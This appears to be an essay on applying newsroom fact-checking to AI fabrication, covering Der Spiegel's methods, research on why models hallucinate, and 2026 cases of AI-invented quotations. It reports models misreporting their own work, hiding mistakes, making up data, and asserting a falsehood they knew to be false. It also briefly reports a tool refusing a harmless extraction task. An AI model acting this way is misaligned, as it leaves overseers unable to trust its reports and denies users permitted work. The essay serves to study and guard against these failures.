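# Lessons from newsroom fact-checking for catching fluent fabrication by AI

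## How newsrooms check facts, and what models invent

Newsroom fact-checking means confirming what a text states before it is published. (The term also covers the newer practice of publicly rating politicians' claims after they have made them.) The hardest texts to check are those that read well but are partly invented. Reporters have made up quotations, people and whole events, and their colleagues have passed the copy because nothing in it looked wrong. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write by producing likely continuations, now also produce fluent text that is partly invented.

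A fabrication is a quotation, person, document, event or result that does not exist but is presented as real, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A fluent fabrication is so plausible that its wording does not reveal it. Newsrooms have decades of practice against both. Some of their methods need only evidence and a checker who did not write the text, while others work because a human writer can lose a job or a lawsuit, which a model cannot.

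### Who checks, and when

Most daily newspapers have no separate fact-checkers. The reporter is responsible for a story's accuracy, the editor handling it asks how the reporter knows, and a copy editor, if the paper still employs one, catches misspelt names and sums that do not add up. They have only hours, work largely from the text itself, and seldom ring the sources again. If they miss a mistake, the paper may run a correction later. In *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, Janssen draws on his years in the documentation department of the German weekly Der Spiegel and advises newsrooms without such a department to have reporters and editors double-check dates, names, quotations and sources. This is sound advice for catching slips, but it offers little protection against a reporter who invents material, because it relies partly on that reporter to do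 the checking.

Some American magazines employ checkers, people other than the writer who go through the facts again once a draft is finished or nearly so. In 2010 The New Yorker had sixteen, according to Craig Silverman's report in the Columbia Journalism Review, while The New York Times Magazine had fewer and also used freelancers. According to Poynter (2012), many, perhaps most, large American consumer magazines used to have full-time checkers, and a checking department was a mark of seriousness. By 2012 publishers saw such departments as a luxury, though Vanity Fair, Esquire, Wired and Popular Mechanics still paid for them, as did The New Yorker. Poynter added that magazines far too often gave the draft to an untrained intern, which it did not count as fact-checking.

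Der Spiegel built a larger checking department. Its publisher, Rudolf Augstein, ordered an archive of press clippings in 1947. When an archivist pointed out a serious error in an article already in print, Augstein gruffly told the archive to check earlier in future. Janssen traces the department's checking duties to that exchange, and rules of June 1949 already required a check on every fact. By 2010 the department had about eighty full-time jobs, including database staff. Its checkers specialise by subject, and the one who handled medical stories had worked as a doctor.

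In the German arrangement, the same people do the research and the checking, which sets it apart more than its size does. Axel Pult, then the department's deputy head, gave the Columbia Journalism Review a deliberately simplified timetable in which the staff find material for the writers from Monday to Wednesday and check the articles on Thursday and Friday. An American checker usually sees the piece only near the end. At the Hamburg conference where Silverman met Pult, someone had asked whether checking one's own research was a conflict of interest. Pult didn't think so. He said it would be a problem if people checked their own writing, but the author always adds a good deal of new material. He also found that the staff start the week as part of the author's team and become more adversarial as it goes on.

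A checker who also did the research can catch what the author adds to it. He is less likely to catch a mistake in the research itself, because he will probably trust the sources he chose. The American checker comes to the text without having done the research and knows less about the subject. Neither arrangement is clearly better, and the same trade-off applies when one model both gathers the material for a text and checks it.

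Der Spiegel's fact-checking department had eighty jobs, but the Online News Association's *Case Study* reports that the magazine later published too many articles a day for the department to check them all. Der Spiegel began to experiment with an AI tool for routine verification.

### Four kinds of fabrication

In December 2018 Claas Relotius, a four-time winner of Germany's Reporterpreis, resigned from Der Spiegel over invented reporting. MediaPost's *'Der Spiegel' Story On Rural America Isn't Fact-Checked, Loaded With Inaccuracies* (2018) grouped him with Jayson Blair of The New York Times, Stephen Glass of The New Republic and Jack Kelley of USA Today. Der Spiegel had the largest checking department of any magazine in the world, so a checking department does not by itself stop a determined fabricator. Whether checkers catch a fabrication depends largely on what the writer invents, and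 it helps to distinguish four things that people often treat as one.

A writer can change the wording or sense of what a real speaker said. This usually happens through honest errors, such as bad notes, a loose translation or an editor's tidying, which generally distort something real. The Washington Post once had to explain that advisers at the community group ACORN had not posed as a prostitute and a pimp; two conservatives had posed as a pimp and a prostitute and asked the advisers for tax tips. The people and events were real, but the mistaken sentence had the roles wrong. Models make similar errors when they summarise or quote a document. In 2025, tests by the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases examined, according to Voronoi, though that figure covers far more than altered quotations, and newer systems have since replaced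 the ones tested.

Inventing a quotation for a real person is different, since there is no original to compare it with. A careless writer may attribute a real remark to the wrong person but rarely makes up a new one, so a wholly invented quotation suggests fraud when the writer is human. When a model invents one, it shows only that the model was asked for a quotation or was writing the kind of passage that usually contains one.

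Human fabricators typically invent people or organisations because a source who does not exist cannot complain to the editor. Glass, for example, made up a software company. An honest mistake almost never produces an entirely fictional person, but a model can produce one, particularly when the prompt calls for an expert or a case history and the source material contains none.

Models stand out for inventing documents. Human fabricators do forge papers, usually when someone has begun to ask questions, but a reporter who cites a nonexistent book is likely to be caught because anyone can look it up. Being caught has no consequences for a model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than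 $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted fifteen nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count rose partly because more lawyers used models and more people looked for fabrications, so it doesn't measure how often models fabricate. The cases do show that trained professionals sign documents containing invented citations.

Made-up data belong in the same group, because no measurement produced them. Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six cases in September 2026 in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data. An editor therefore needs to check both the model's work and its account of that work, such as which files it read, which tests it ran and which sources it consulted.

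### Why a model produces plausible falsehoods

Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, a wider term than fabrication because it also covers errors such as a wrong date for a real event. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the most developed account of where they come from. They asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each returned a different title that was credible for a computer scientist but wrong, and none gave the correct year. They also asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

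During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts follow patterns, such as spellings and the usual form of a dissertation title. A particular stranger's birthday doesn't, and no number of other people's birthdays helps to predict it. The model therefore learns very well what birthdays and dissertation titles look like, but may learn nothing about a particular one. When the fact is missing, the model can still produce an answer in the right form, which makes the answer plausible.

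Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose someone uses the model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, from a pile that is half and half. The share it sorts wrongly sets a floor under the share of errors it will generate:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the middle term is about 0.003. If the training text held no information on the person, the model's sorting error is near one half, no better than a coin toss, and the bound implies that nearly every date it generates will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model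 fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Both results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

The bound does not mean that every model must hallucinate. As the paper points out, a program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements. The bound allows this because the program's δ is very large. The question is why later training, which developers often use to reduce hallucination, does not push models further toward saying "I don't know."

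Kalai and colleagues blame the marking scheme. Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, and guessing beats declining to answer whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.4, and declining would be better. Developers who tune their models for the usual tests are therefore tuning them to make specific guesses, since tests give credit for an exact date but not for "sometime in autumn". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that developers often let one model grade another, and that such graders favour longer answers and often pass incorrect but fluent ones. If so, part of the training directly rewards fluent fabrication.

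Earlier surveys listed many other causes, including randomness in the choice of each word. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also cites evidence that a model may answer from what its training text said instead of the document it was given. Attaching the source to the prompt therefore helps an editor but doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the source.

A model answering from its training produces true and false sentences by the same process and in the same tone. This differs from lying, because a liar tries to make others believe something he doesn't, whereas inventing the dissertation titles required no belief about the real one. It also differs from ordinary carelessness, in which a reporter misreads his notes, because the model has no notes.

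The line between fabrication and lying is sometimes unclear. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false explanations. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 could identify 87%. A more recent case is closer to lying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which instructions press the model to contradict what it has stated elsewhere. The model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its written reasoning that the claim was false and judging the request to be low in harm. Ordinary fabrication needs no such request and no motive, so checkers can't rely on motive to predict which details are false. A person who fabricates tends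 to invent what improves the story, but a model may invent details as minor as a page number.

### How often current models do it

Published hallucination rates count different things, so no single figure shows how often models invent facts. The most useful independent test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests models on factual questions from business, law, health, science and other fields. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. By early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

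Voss puts Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate at 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. For Gemini, those are at most 55 in a hundred, so it gives at most about two wrong answers per hundred questions, not four. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones), 67. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, or roughly one in eight of its full answers, and only 9 refusals or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore above 50%, which means it usually guesses when it does not know.

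*Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, led on factual recall at its release but ranked fifteenth at avoiding hallucination. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on the public part of the test, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can do well on the hallucination measure by declining to answer most questions, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on it.

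OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test closer to daily use, based on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error a user had flagged. OpenAI chose these conversations because they provoke hallucination, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The card also covers false reports by the models about their own work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit claims of actions or checks that a model had not carried out, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. These comparisons do not show how often either model does these things in ordinary use.

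Older figures are useful mainly for showing how fast models have changed. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate was 17% and the best accuracy was 57%, on a question set it has since revised. The comparison with today's 4% and 79% is rough, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

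Nobody should apply an error rate from short questions to a long article. The models on this test answer from memory, without a web search, which is harder than much real work. But an article makes many claims, any of which could be wrong. AIgazine, summarising OpenAI's own tests of the older GPT-5.2 on chat-like prompts, reports that 0.8% of claims were wrong but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. At 0.8% per claim, and if errors were independent, a feature with a hundred checkable statements would more often than not contain a false one, and an editor could not tell which from the prose.

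### Whether easy reading makes a claim more believable

Some experimental evidence suggests that readers more readily accept text that is easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, and the less legible ones at about chance.

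A larger body of work uses repetition, which also makes a sentence easier to process. Typically, people read a list of trivia statements, return minutes or weeks later, and rate the truth of statements on a second list that mixes old and new ones. They rate the old ones as truer. Dechêne and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, pooled 51 such studies and found a gap of about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by psychology's standards. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted facts the participants knew.

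Applying these findings to a model's well-written paragraph is a reasonable inference, but the experiments tested legible print and repetition, not good prose. The participants were also ordinary volunteers judging single sentences with no way to look anything up, whereas a trained checker can look things up and is employed to doubt. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020) suggests that the job itself helps. Brashier and colleagues asked people to judge accuracy at the first reading, and repetition then no longer made falsehoods more believable to those who had the relevant knowledge. These experiments did not test whether professional checkers are immune. Checkers are probably most vulnerable before they look anything up, when they are short of time and deciding which sentences seem to need it.

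## Marking every claim that can be checked

In a claim-by-claim check, the checker marks every verifiable statement in the text and confirms each one against evidence, so nobody has to judge by eye which sentences need looking up. Der Spiegel has made its rules for this public, in English in Janssen's chapter and in German in *Fact-Checking*, Netzwerk Recherche's proceedings of the 2010 Hamburg conference.

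### Der Spiegel's rules

Once the manuscript is finished and edited, the author hands it to the checker along with his research material. The checker underlines every statement about a person or thing that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses standard marks to show whether each is correct (a tick), incorrect or impossible to establish. He writes corrections in red in the margin, with a source for every factual correction and every quotation. Since the whole department uses the same marks, a colleague can see from the page which claims are still open.

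The checker should consult sources beyond the author's own, better ones if possible, and may treat a statement as verified only when reliable sources or experts confirm it. Janssen prefers originals, such as the full study instead of the press release, but practice varied by subject. Maximilian Schaefer, who checked science articles, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his section consulted the scientists' papers, while the politics checkers relied more on comparing press reports.

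The checker and author then go through the marks together. The checker must report every contradiction he found and every statement he could not verify, and the two talk until they agree on a final version. The author makes the changes. The checker ticks each one made and marks each one rejected "n.ü.", a German abbreviation for "not adopted". Then he checks the corrections and anything else that has changed. This last step needs more care with a model. A reporter fixing a date usually changes only the date, but a model may reword the whole paragraph, and every reworded sentence needs checking again.

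When time is short, Janssen's list puts these items first:

- dates and times
- contradictions within the text
- people's names and positions
- quotations, including whether the article uses them in their proper context
- the age and reliability of the sources

Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team* reports that the checkers sometimes have only about thirty minutes before an article goes online, and that in those cases they focus on much the same items. The German rules add figures and a check of whether the news could be true and whether similar reports have appeared before. This plausibility check is a quick way to catch a garbled agency report, but it works poorly on model output.

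### Twenty minutes on one sentence

Klaus Falkenberg, a Der Spiegel checker, recorded how he checked a sentence calling coffee the world's second-largest commodity market after crude oil. The writer had taken the claim from a newspaper. The magazine's archive held 29 articles with the same claim, none of which gave a source. Wikipedia called it a common mistake and cited a trade journal for a narrower version, that coffee was the second most valuable commodity exported by developing countries. The journal article cited three international organisations.

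One of these, the International Coffee Organization, published only quantities. The UN's food and agriculture statistics had values, and put the trade in raw coffee at $13.6 billion in 2007, behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken. UN trade data showed that the narrower version had been out of date for years. Falkenberg tried one last way to save the sentence, which was to look at trading on commodity exchanges, and found coffee in eighteenth place. He marked the claim false and it came out of the manuscript. The work took twenty minutes and cost nothing in database fees. (The account in Netzwerk Recherche ranks coffee fifth among farm products after naming five that were ahead of it, so even this demonstration went to press with a contradiction.)

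The 29 articles were very weak evidence, because they may all have copied the same mistake. Falkenberg settled the question only when he reached the organisations that had collected the numbers. Copied mistakes are a particular danger with models, which are likely to repeat an error that appears many times in their training text. A checker who counts search results will then find many that agree with the model.

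### The Hamburg count

In 2008 a student at the University of Hamburg counted every change the fact-checking department made to a single issue of Der Spiegel and found 1,153. Janssen reports that, excluding spelling and style, these included 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages, more than 85% of them relevant or very relevant. The 449 is probably a slip, because the department's earlier German account gives 559 mistakes, and another contributor to the same volume, reporting on Janssen's talk, wrote of more than 550. Even with the lower figure, the checkers made 849 substantive changes to one issue.

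The count is good evidence that line-by-line checking finds many errors in professional reporters' manuscripts, even after editing. It covers only the errors checkers found, so it can't be used to tell how many they missed. The checkers may also sometimes have been wrong, since authors rejected about one in eight of some 1,400 proposed changes. The checkers themselves judged that most of the corrections were relevant.

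Without checkers, the magazine might not have printed all these errors. Some writers may have been careless because they knew someone would check. Several checkers said this to the commission that investigated Claas Relotius's fabrications, whose final report is Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). One said that some editors used the checking department to make badly researched stories printable.

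A low number of corrections is harder to interpret. The commission heard about "white" manuscripts, which were almost free of marks because the checker responsible for Relotius's section had corrected so little. His colleagues found this very unusual, and when the department rechecked the Relotius articles, it found glaring failures in his work. An editor who gets a model's draft back with few corrections therefore needs to know what the checker looked up. The checker could show this by noting a source beside each claim, including the correct ones.

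### A worked example

The following paragraph resembles what a model might write if asked to turn a few notes into a short news report. The town and people in it are fictional.

> Quillhaven town council voted 7–4 on Tuesday 3 March to close the Brindle Street library, which opened in 1931. The closure will save £240,000 a year, about 12% of the £1.6 million library budget. Mayor Odette Farrowby, a former librarian, called it "the hardest vote of my career". Rain drummed on the chamber roof as she spoke, and a woman in the back row wept.

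| | Claim | Evidence | Mark | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council voted to close the library | Official record of the meeting | Correct | 5 |
| 2 | The vote was on Tuesday 3 March | Same record | Correct | 1 |
| 3 | The vote was 7–4 | Same record: 7–3, one abstention | Incorrect | 1 |
| 4 | The library opened in 1931 | Town archive | Correct | 10 |
| 5 | Closure will save £240,000 a year | Council finance report | Correct | 5 |
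| 6 | The library budget is £1.6 million | Same report | Correct | 2 |
| 7 | The saving is about 12% of the budget | Arithmetic: 15% | Incorrect | 1 |
| 8 | Odette Farrowby is mayor | Council website | Correct | 2 |
| 9 | She is a former librarian | Official biography: she taught chemistry | Incorrect | 5 |
| 10 | She called it "the hardest vote of my career" | Recording and local press: no trace | Not verifiable | 15 |
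| 11 | Rain drummed on the roof as she spoke | Weather station: rain that evening, but nothing audible on the recording | Not verifiable | 5 |
| 12 | A woman in the back row wept | Recording shows only the platform | Not verifiable | 3 |

Six claims are correct, three are incorrect and three are not verifiable. A stricter checker would also call claim 5 imprecise if the finance report gives the saving as an estimate. The times are assumptions, and fairly generous to the checker, given that the coffee sentence alone took twenty minutes. Even so, checking 65 words takes 55 minutes. At that rate, a feature with a hundred claims would take more than seven and a half hours.

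With only half an hour, the checker could fetch the record of the meeting, confirm the date, do the sum, look up the mayor and listen to the recording. These checks take 29 minutes and find two of the three errors, plus the missing quotation. He could use the last minute to read the vote count in the meeting record. Der Spiegel's order of priority works well here, though partly because the errors in this example are in the kinds of claims it ranks high.

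### Systems that split text automatically

Researchers who measure the accuracy of models have automated the same procedure. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes an early system, FActScore, from 2023. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a reference source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. The Quillhaven paragraph would score 6 out of 12, or 50%.

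FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the information in the source does not conflict or overlap. The equal weighting makes the score unsuitable for deciding whether to publish, because a false claim that the mayor took a bribe would lower a text's score no more than a wrong opening year. The score also does not distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it merely fails to support, and an editor has to treat these differently.

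The score also depends on how finely the program splits the text. If the list for Quillhaven included "the town has a council" and "there is a library on Brindle Street", the score would rise to 8 out of 14, or 57%, with no change to the paragraph. To address this, *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes measures of whether a list of claims is complete and correct, and proposes using them as rewards to train a model to split text better.

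Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) went beyond biographies, the subject FActScore was built around. It extracts the claims, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and then drops claims it considers irrelevant. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE gave better evaluations than FActScore, but critics found that the last step also threw out many checkable claims. Those critics built VeriScore, which doesn't treat every atomic claim as verifiable and avoids the extra work of rewriting. Leaving out unverifiable claims makes sense for comparing models, but it can be harmful for an editor. If a system dropped the claims about the rain and the weeping woman, the Quillhaven paragraph would score 60% and its least supported sentence would disappear from the results.

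*CREDENCE* (2026) tests whether splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate. A small language model judged whether retrieved evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, first with the claim whole and then split. Splitting raised accuracy on all five test sets. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where the claims are simple, but 25.8 points on SciFact, which contains complicated scientific assertions. In one SciFact case, the verdict depended on a single detail about the degeneration of certain nerve cells, and it was correct once the model judged that detail separately. Human checkers probably benefit from splitting long technical sentences for the same reason.

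*CREDENCE* is less clear about how the system combined its verdicts. In one place it describes a majority vote, in which two true parts would outweigh one false part. Elsewhere it gives a stricter rule, under which a claim is refuted if any part is refuted, and undecided if no part is refuted but at least one lacks enough evidence. Only the stricter rule is useful to a newsroom, because a sentence with one false part still needs correcting.

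Der Spiegel's own experimental tool follows a similar plan. As the Online News Association describes it, the tool extracts factual statements, compares each with a model's stored knowledge and with web searches, and assigns a confidence score. Statements with low scores go to a human checker. The weak point is that a false statement can score high. Coffee's supposed second place could easily do so, because so many articles repeat it, and then no human would check it. The case study gives no figures for how often this happens.

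### What splitting misses

A text can consist entirely of true claims and still mislead. Suppose the Quillhaven council had voted on the same evening to build a larger library next door. Every statement about the closure could be correct, and a checker working down the list would never find out that the text had omitted the new library. Checkers told the Der Spiegel commission that editors sometimes left out facts that did not fit the story. One said that, shortly before printing, editors quite often wanted facts bent until the text was only just no longer false.

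A checker can find an omission in a model's summary only by reading the original document, which takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

An article can also connect true facts wrongly. The commission describes an article that opened with the Taliban executing a woman in Kabul's Ghazi stadium in 1999, and then moved to a football match in 2012 in what the article called the same stadium. Both events took place, but the match was in a neighbouring stadium about 750 metres away. The author explained that everyone he dealt with there used the name Ghazi for the whole site. A checker who listed only the execution and the match would have passed both, so the list needed a third entry for "same stadium".

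Causal claims need their own entries too. The commission quotes E. M. Forster's example of a plot, in which the king dies and then the queen dies of grief. It says journalists must often write that they don't know why she died. Underlining words such as "because", "despite" and "after" is as important as underlining names.

Implied claims are harder to mark because no specific words state them. "The mayor, whose brother is a builder, voted for the closure" does not accuse anyone of corruption, but many readers would take it that way. Der Spiegel's rules require each fact to be right in context as well as on its own, but they don't give a method for checking this. One way is to write down what an ordinary reader would conclude from the passage and check that as a further claim.

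### Statements that no archive can confirm

In Der Spiegel's first account of the Relotius affair, Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's chief editors, described what its checkers had taken on trust. In a passage quoted by the blogger ayjay in *advice for Der Spiegel*, he distinguished small facts, which the department could look up, from reporting at the scene, which rested on the "fundamental trust" that editors give their journalists. The Columbia Journalism Review mentions details that no archive records, such as a Tom Petty song playing in an embattled abortion clinic and the words a young Syrian refugee sang as she walked through a Turkish city.

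Der Spiegel's rules allowed for this by setting softer criteria for reportage than for news and asking for only limited checking of descriptions of places and social settings. When Juan Moreno, the reporter who exposed Relotius, warned the checker about an article the two reporters had written together, the checker answered that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

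Yet the checkers could have checked much of what they let through. ayjay points to Relotius's article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota, in which two local people found many errors that the department could have caught. The commission also found many factual errors in his work that the checkers had missed, and thought that together they might have led to a different view of it. This suggests that errors in the checkable claims should reduce trust in the claims that can't be checked. In the Quillhaven paragraph, three of the nine claims that the checker could settle were wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the claim about the weeping woman.

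"Not verifiable" can also mean that nobody has yet thought of a way to check the claim. Der Spiegel's picture checkers once had to date a photograph of Mohammed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers. The date on a newspaper beside him was unreadable, but they could make out a football score of 3:4. The German football association's archive showed that Schalke had lost 3:4 to Wattenscheid on 15 August 1992, and the publisher's archive confirmed that the newspaper was from the following day.

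If the search fails, a human author who was at the scene may still have notes, a photograph or a recording. Even without them, an editor who has reason to trust the author may print the detail because he says he saw it. A model was never at the scene. Its draft draws on its training text and on material that the user or a search supplied, so a detail about the scene either comes from somebody's account or has no witness. If an editor asks the model which it was, that answer also needs checking.

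The reviewer therefore has to look for that account. If the reporter's notes mention the rain in Quillhaven, an editor can treat it like his other observations. If a local newspaper mentioned it, the article can attribute it to the newspaper. If the reviewer finds neither, he should cut the detail. Der Spiegel's 1949 rules advised leaving out doubtful information rather than risking a false report. Adding "reportedly" would make matters worse, because the word implies that a report exists.

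This will sometimes remove something true. It did rain in Quillhaven that evening, but a model with no record of the weather could just as easily have written the same sentence about a dry night, so the sentence was not evidence of rain. If the rain matters to the story, the reporter can cite the weather station for it, but the station's records wouldn't support the detail about drumming on the roof.

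When a model reports that it ran a test or opened a file, the computer system may have kept a record. The reviewer should look for that step in the system's log and mark the claim against it. If there is no log, the claim is unconfirmed, and someone has to run the test because cutting the sentence is not enough.

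## Tracing quotations and citations to their originals

A writer who uses quotation marks promises that the speaker used those words, and a writer who cites a work promises that it exists. Both promises are easier to check than most claims because the writer has identified a source. In 2026, several publishers printed quotations that models had made up. In most of these cases, a quick check of the original would have exposed the fabrication.

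### How a paraphrase became a quotation

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used plotting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer with little supervision, and a blog in the agent's name had then attacked him. He described this on his own blog, and the article attributed quotations to it that he had never written.

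Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters on the byline, later explained what he had done. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints his statement. He was in bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from the day before, and the mistake took six steps:

1. He tried an experimental AI tool that was meant to pull verbatim passages from the post into a list for his outline.
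2. The tool refused to process the post, because it described harassment.
3. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. He came away from that conversation with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words instead of the words themselves.
5. He put the paraphrase into his outline notes as quotations.
6. He moved the quotations into the draft without comparing them with the post.

Edwards wanted the tool to copy existing text, which looks like one of the safest uses of a model. ChatGPT had the whole post, so missing information doesn't explain the error. A model's paraphrase is acceptable as a paraphrase, and this one became a fabrication only when it was put in quotation marks. Edwards's statement doesn't make clear whether he or ChatGPT added them. Once the sentences were in his notes, nothing distinguished them from passages he had copied himself. His co-author trusted him to supply accurate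 quotations.

Shambaugh, the man misquoted, was the first to object in detail. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that Ars Technica had never contacted him and that the quotations did not exist. One of them had him warning that agents could research people, "generate personalized narratives" and publish them at scale. This is close to his real view, since he wrote in the same post that one person with a hundred agents could gather information, add false details and harm thousands of people. An editor who knew his opinions would have had no reason to question the quotation. 404 Media searched his blog for another of the quotations, about the blurring boundary between human intent and machine output, and reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that it wasn't there either.

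Shambaugh had set up his site to block AI programs, and he guessed that a model had failed to open the page and invented something plausible. Edwards's account is different, and more likely to be right because it is first-hand. But a checker doesn't need to know which is true to find the false quotations, since comparing the article with the post exposes them.

Readers noticed too, including regular commenters on Ars Technica. According to the retraction notice quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the article went up at 2:40 in the afternoon and came down at 4:22. Edwards says he asked for its removal himself when he realised what had happened.

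Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and presented as a demonstration, according to its *Editor's Note* (2026). That rule covers what is published, but this mistake happened in a reporter's notes, and Edwards could say sincerely that he and his colleague had written the article themselves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* fits the case better because its staff treat anything a generative tool produces as unvetted source material. Under such a rule, someone would have had to check the list in the outline before quoting from it. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards and, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), promised readers a guide to how it does and doesn't use AI.

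### Three errors that lasted longer

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had secured a majority government after several members of the opposition Conservative Party crossed the floor to join his Liberals. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that these "turncoats" should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". The next day a reader replied to the reporter's post on Bluesky, saying she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark, and asked where it came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports that the newspaper blamed the delay on the reporter's not using Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times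 Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation had by then also run on page A7 of the printed paper.

A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with purported quotations from it. The remark the Times printed was the tool's own summary. The reporter could have checked the quotation against the video, but the link may have made the quotation look better supported than it was.

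The newspaper's AI policy, as Cyca quotes it, requires any use of generative AI to begin with facts that its journalists have vetted. A reporter who asks a tool to find a speech doesn't have the speech yet, so she has to vet it after the tool returns it.

The Danish newspaper Berlingske had a similar failure in May. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), an article about a report from Denmark's economic advisers on protecting drinking water contained invented quotations, passages and people. Someone alerted the newspaper, which sent the journalist home the same month over "incorrect use of an AI tool". An outside consultant examined the journalist's other articles since the new year and found no further errors of that kind, only small mistakes, unrelated to AI, in four articles. The advisers' report is public, so a checker could have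 tested any quotation against it in a few minutes, though the invented people would have needed a separate search.

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects our sense of reality, had far more editing than any of these articles. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts five editorial rounds, 15 months of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. The editors and proofreaders challenged citations. Five days after publication, New York Times reporter Ben Mullin called to ask whether Rosenbaum had a citation for a quotation the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days later, the Times reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum eventually found 26 quotations that did not hold up.

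He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. Early on, he writes, its inventions were easy to spot. They included web addresses that led nowhere, false identification numbers and quotations with no source. Later the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If he is right, some quotations may have been correct in an early draft and wrong in the printed book, and each round of editing could have altered more of them. Editors who look for awkward sentences are unlikely to catch such a change, because it makes the sentence read better.

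Outsiders exposed the errors at Ars Technica and the Times and in Rosenbaum's book. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that a freelancer warned the Columbia Journalism Review about suspected AI-generated inaccuracies in a Dutch write-up of the magazine's own work. Editors may catch false quotations too, but the ones they cut before publication seldom become news. We also don't know how many go unnoticed because, as Cyca worries, no reader tries to verify them. But Iris had only a month and a speaker to go on, while the reporter had a link to a video.

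### Checking a quotation

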